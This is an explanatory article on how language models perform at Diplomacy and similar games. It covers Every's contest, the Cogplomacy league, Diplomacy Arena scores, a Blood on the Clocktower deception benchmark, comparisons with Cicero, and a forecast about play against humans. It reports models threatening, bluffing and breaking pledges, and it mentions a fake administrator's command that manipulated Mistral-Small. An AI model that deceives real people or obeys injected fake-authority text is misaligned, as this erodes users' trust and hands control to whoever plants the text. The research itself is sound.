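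Jo Pforr, a reader commenting on Every's chart, pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to have a higher average and a higher best score with the aggressive prompt, but that its results also varied far more. That variation is to be expected in a game where the six other players may notice that someone attacks at every opportunity.

All this makes it risky to treat the models' behaviour in the June contest as fixed traits. According to Every's newsletter, DeepSeek's R1 changed its personality depending on which country it was playing. Nobody had asked R1 for a threat when it sent its most famous message, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight", but the team had put it in a war game that it could win only by conquest.

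Every announced a tournament for September 2025, with a $1,000 prize, in which people would compete by writing instructions for a model. The AI company Softmax has since started a similar contest, *Cogplomacy*, a full-press league that had passed its 475th round in 2026. Claude plays for every entrant that uses a language model, and those entrants differ only in their prompts. Ratings ranged from 850 for the lowest of seven entrants to 1,158 for the leader. The league doesn't publish a margin of error, and an entrant may use a simple scripted player instead of Claude, but a gap of that size suggests that a good prompt helps a great deal even when the model is the same.

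Softmax's rules also address two problems in the earlier contests. If a game reaches its turn limit without a winner, each player's share of the points equals its share of the supply centres, so a peaceful player with eight centres gets about 24% instead of nothing. Players can attach a formal pledge to a message, promising to keep the peace, stay out of a province or support another player. The software checks each pledge against the orders and records a broken one as a stab.

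These pledges resemble the contracts that DeepMind's programs signed in 2022, except that players can break them. With pledges, researchers don't have to use unreliable software to find promises in thousands of messages. But they still can't tell from a broken pledge whether the player lied, changed plans or wrote an order badly, and a player can deceive someone in ordinary prose without pledging anything. Players also know each other only by country, so a player who cheats carries no reputation for it into the next game.

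### The Diplomacy Arena scores

CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* lists a larger set of results, with public scores on the test of that name for 15 models released up to late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro leads with 60%, followed by o3 and Grok 4 Fast with 58%, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 57%. The small model AFM-4.5B scores lowest, with 31%.

CodeSOTA, a third party that compares AI tests, does not define the score or give the number of games. The figures can't be shares of the points in games among these 15 models, because such shares would average 14.3% and these average 49%. They may come from games against weaker opponents, as in the tests with France. The top nine models all scored between 53% and 60%, and without a margin of error the differences among them can't be relied on.

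Five of the models had also played in the 2025 benchmark by Duffy and colleagues.

| Model | Average game score as France, 2025 | Diplomacy Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 | 58% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 | 57% |
| o4-mini | 39.1 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 | 38% |

The two orders are the same except that Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash swap places. Two random orders of five models would agree this closely only about 4% of the time. The 2025 scores were so close that their order could easily have been luck, and the second test makes that less likely. If both tests used the same harness, however, its peculiarities may explain the agreement.

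The scores also suggest that newer models were not improving very fast. Google released Gemini 3 Pro seven months after OpenAI released o3, and it scores two points higher. GPT-5 appears only in a "minimal" version, presumably one that does little reasoning before it answers, and scores 54%. But Every had already found that GPT-5 could play badly or well depending on its instructions, so its low score may again reflect the prompt.

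CodeSOTA's list includes no models from 2026, and the closest evidence on those comes from a different game. For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) had AI models play many games of Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team tries to kill the good players before they identify and execute its leader, the Demon. The evil players know who their teammates are and have to invent a consistent story that keeps suspicion away from the Demon. Patel was impressed by how well the models bluffed together, and by how well the good side reasoned together to expose them, but he thought the models still had weaknesses in long-range strategy.

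This makes it likely that newer models can deceive as o3 did in 2025, and can do so with partners. It is weaker evidence of how often they would choose to. An evil player in Clocktower who tells the truth loses, whereas a Diplomacy player can do well by keeping promises, as DeepMind's experiments with punishment showed. Clocktower's evil players also win or lose together, but Diplomacy allies have to cooperate while knowing that either may later do better alone, which requires more of the long-range planning that Patel found lacking.

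### Language models against Cicero

Two language-model programs built for Diplomacy, DipLLM and Richelieu, have played against Cicero, and each program's developers reported that it did better than Cicero. Neither result shows that a general-purpose model has overtaken Cicero at full-press Diplomacy.

DipLLM's developers wrote that it surpassed Cicero after training on only 1.5% as much data. But DipLLM plays no-press Diplomacy, which has no messages, so the comparison tested how the two systems choose moves and did not involve Cicero's language model or filters. Because its developers fine-tuned it for the game, DipLLM is better seen as a way to build a specialist with less data than as a test of what ordinary chatbots can do.

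Richelieu's games against Cicero are more relevant because they allowed messages. But every player in those games was a program, and Cicero's designers had built it to play with people. Its predictions and messages would be less useful with players who had different habits.

SearchBot had scored below average against copies of DORA, and so had DORA against copies of SearchBot, so a result like this may depend on which programs are the other players. A newer program could beat Cicero in games with other language models and still be weaker than Cicero in a league of human players.

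To compare them fairly, someone would have to put Cicero and the newer program in the same seat in turn, against the same kind of opponents. This would take many games. Cicero's score in a single game had a standard deviation of about 28 points in simulations, so to establish a difference of five points at two standard errors, each program would need about

2 × (2 × 28.4 / 5)² ≈ 260 games.

That is easy to do when the opponents are programs. With six people in each two-hour game, it would take more than 3,000 hours of human play for each program.

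### Forty games against people

The results from Every's contest, Cogplomacy and the benchmark with France all come from games among programs, so they don't show how well a general-purpose model would do against people.

A question on Manifold, a prediction site where people bet with play money, describes roughly the test required. *Will general purpose AI models beat average score of human players* asks whether, by 2028, language models will beat the human average over a series of 40 games on webDiplomacy. Its author based it on Cicero's league. Models that also handle images or control robots would qualify if nobody had trained them specifically to play Diplomacy. Bettors put the probability at 56%.

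That figure deserves little weight as a forecast. About a dozen people had traded on the question, staking a total of about 1,300 units of play money. The price also reflects both whether traders thought models could do it and whether they thought anyone would arrange 40 games with people and publish the result. A trader who was certain that models were good enough might still bet against it because they expected nobody to run the games.

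The standard is much lower than Cicero's result, and the question's author added a note stressing that any score above the average is enough. In a game with one program and six people, that means averaging more than 14.3%. Forty games are too few to measure this precisely. If a model's scores varied as much as Cicero's did, its average would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. A model as good as its opponents would pass half the time, and one with a true average of 10% would pass about one time in six. A model with a true average of 20% would fail about one time in ten.

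The terms leave much to the discretion of whoever runs the games. They bar special training but not special prompts, and experience with GPT-5 and Cogplomacy suggests that the prompt could decide the outcome. They also don't specify whether players can send messages, so a no-press series might count, although the comparison with Cicero implies full press.

They also don't set the length of a turn. Every's longest games took 36 hours, which would be 27 minutes a turn over 40 game years with two negotiation turns a year. That is far too slow for blitz, but much of the time was presumably spent waiting for the slowest of seven models, and a single fast model might keep up. In games with a day for each turn, speed would hardly matter, but people would have time to compare what the model had told each of them.

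The terms also leave open whether the other players would know that one of them was a model. Cicero's opponents did not know, and they treated it as they would a person. Players who knew they were dealing with a chatbot could try tricks that would never work on a person, such as the fake administrator's command that improved Turkey's standing with Mistral-Small. A model that is easy to trick in this way could do well in anonymous games but do badly once the other players found out what it was.
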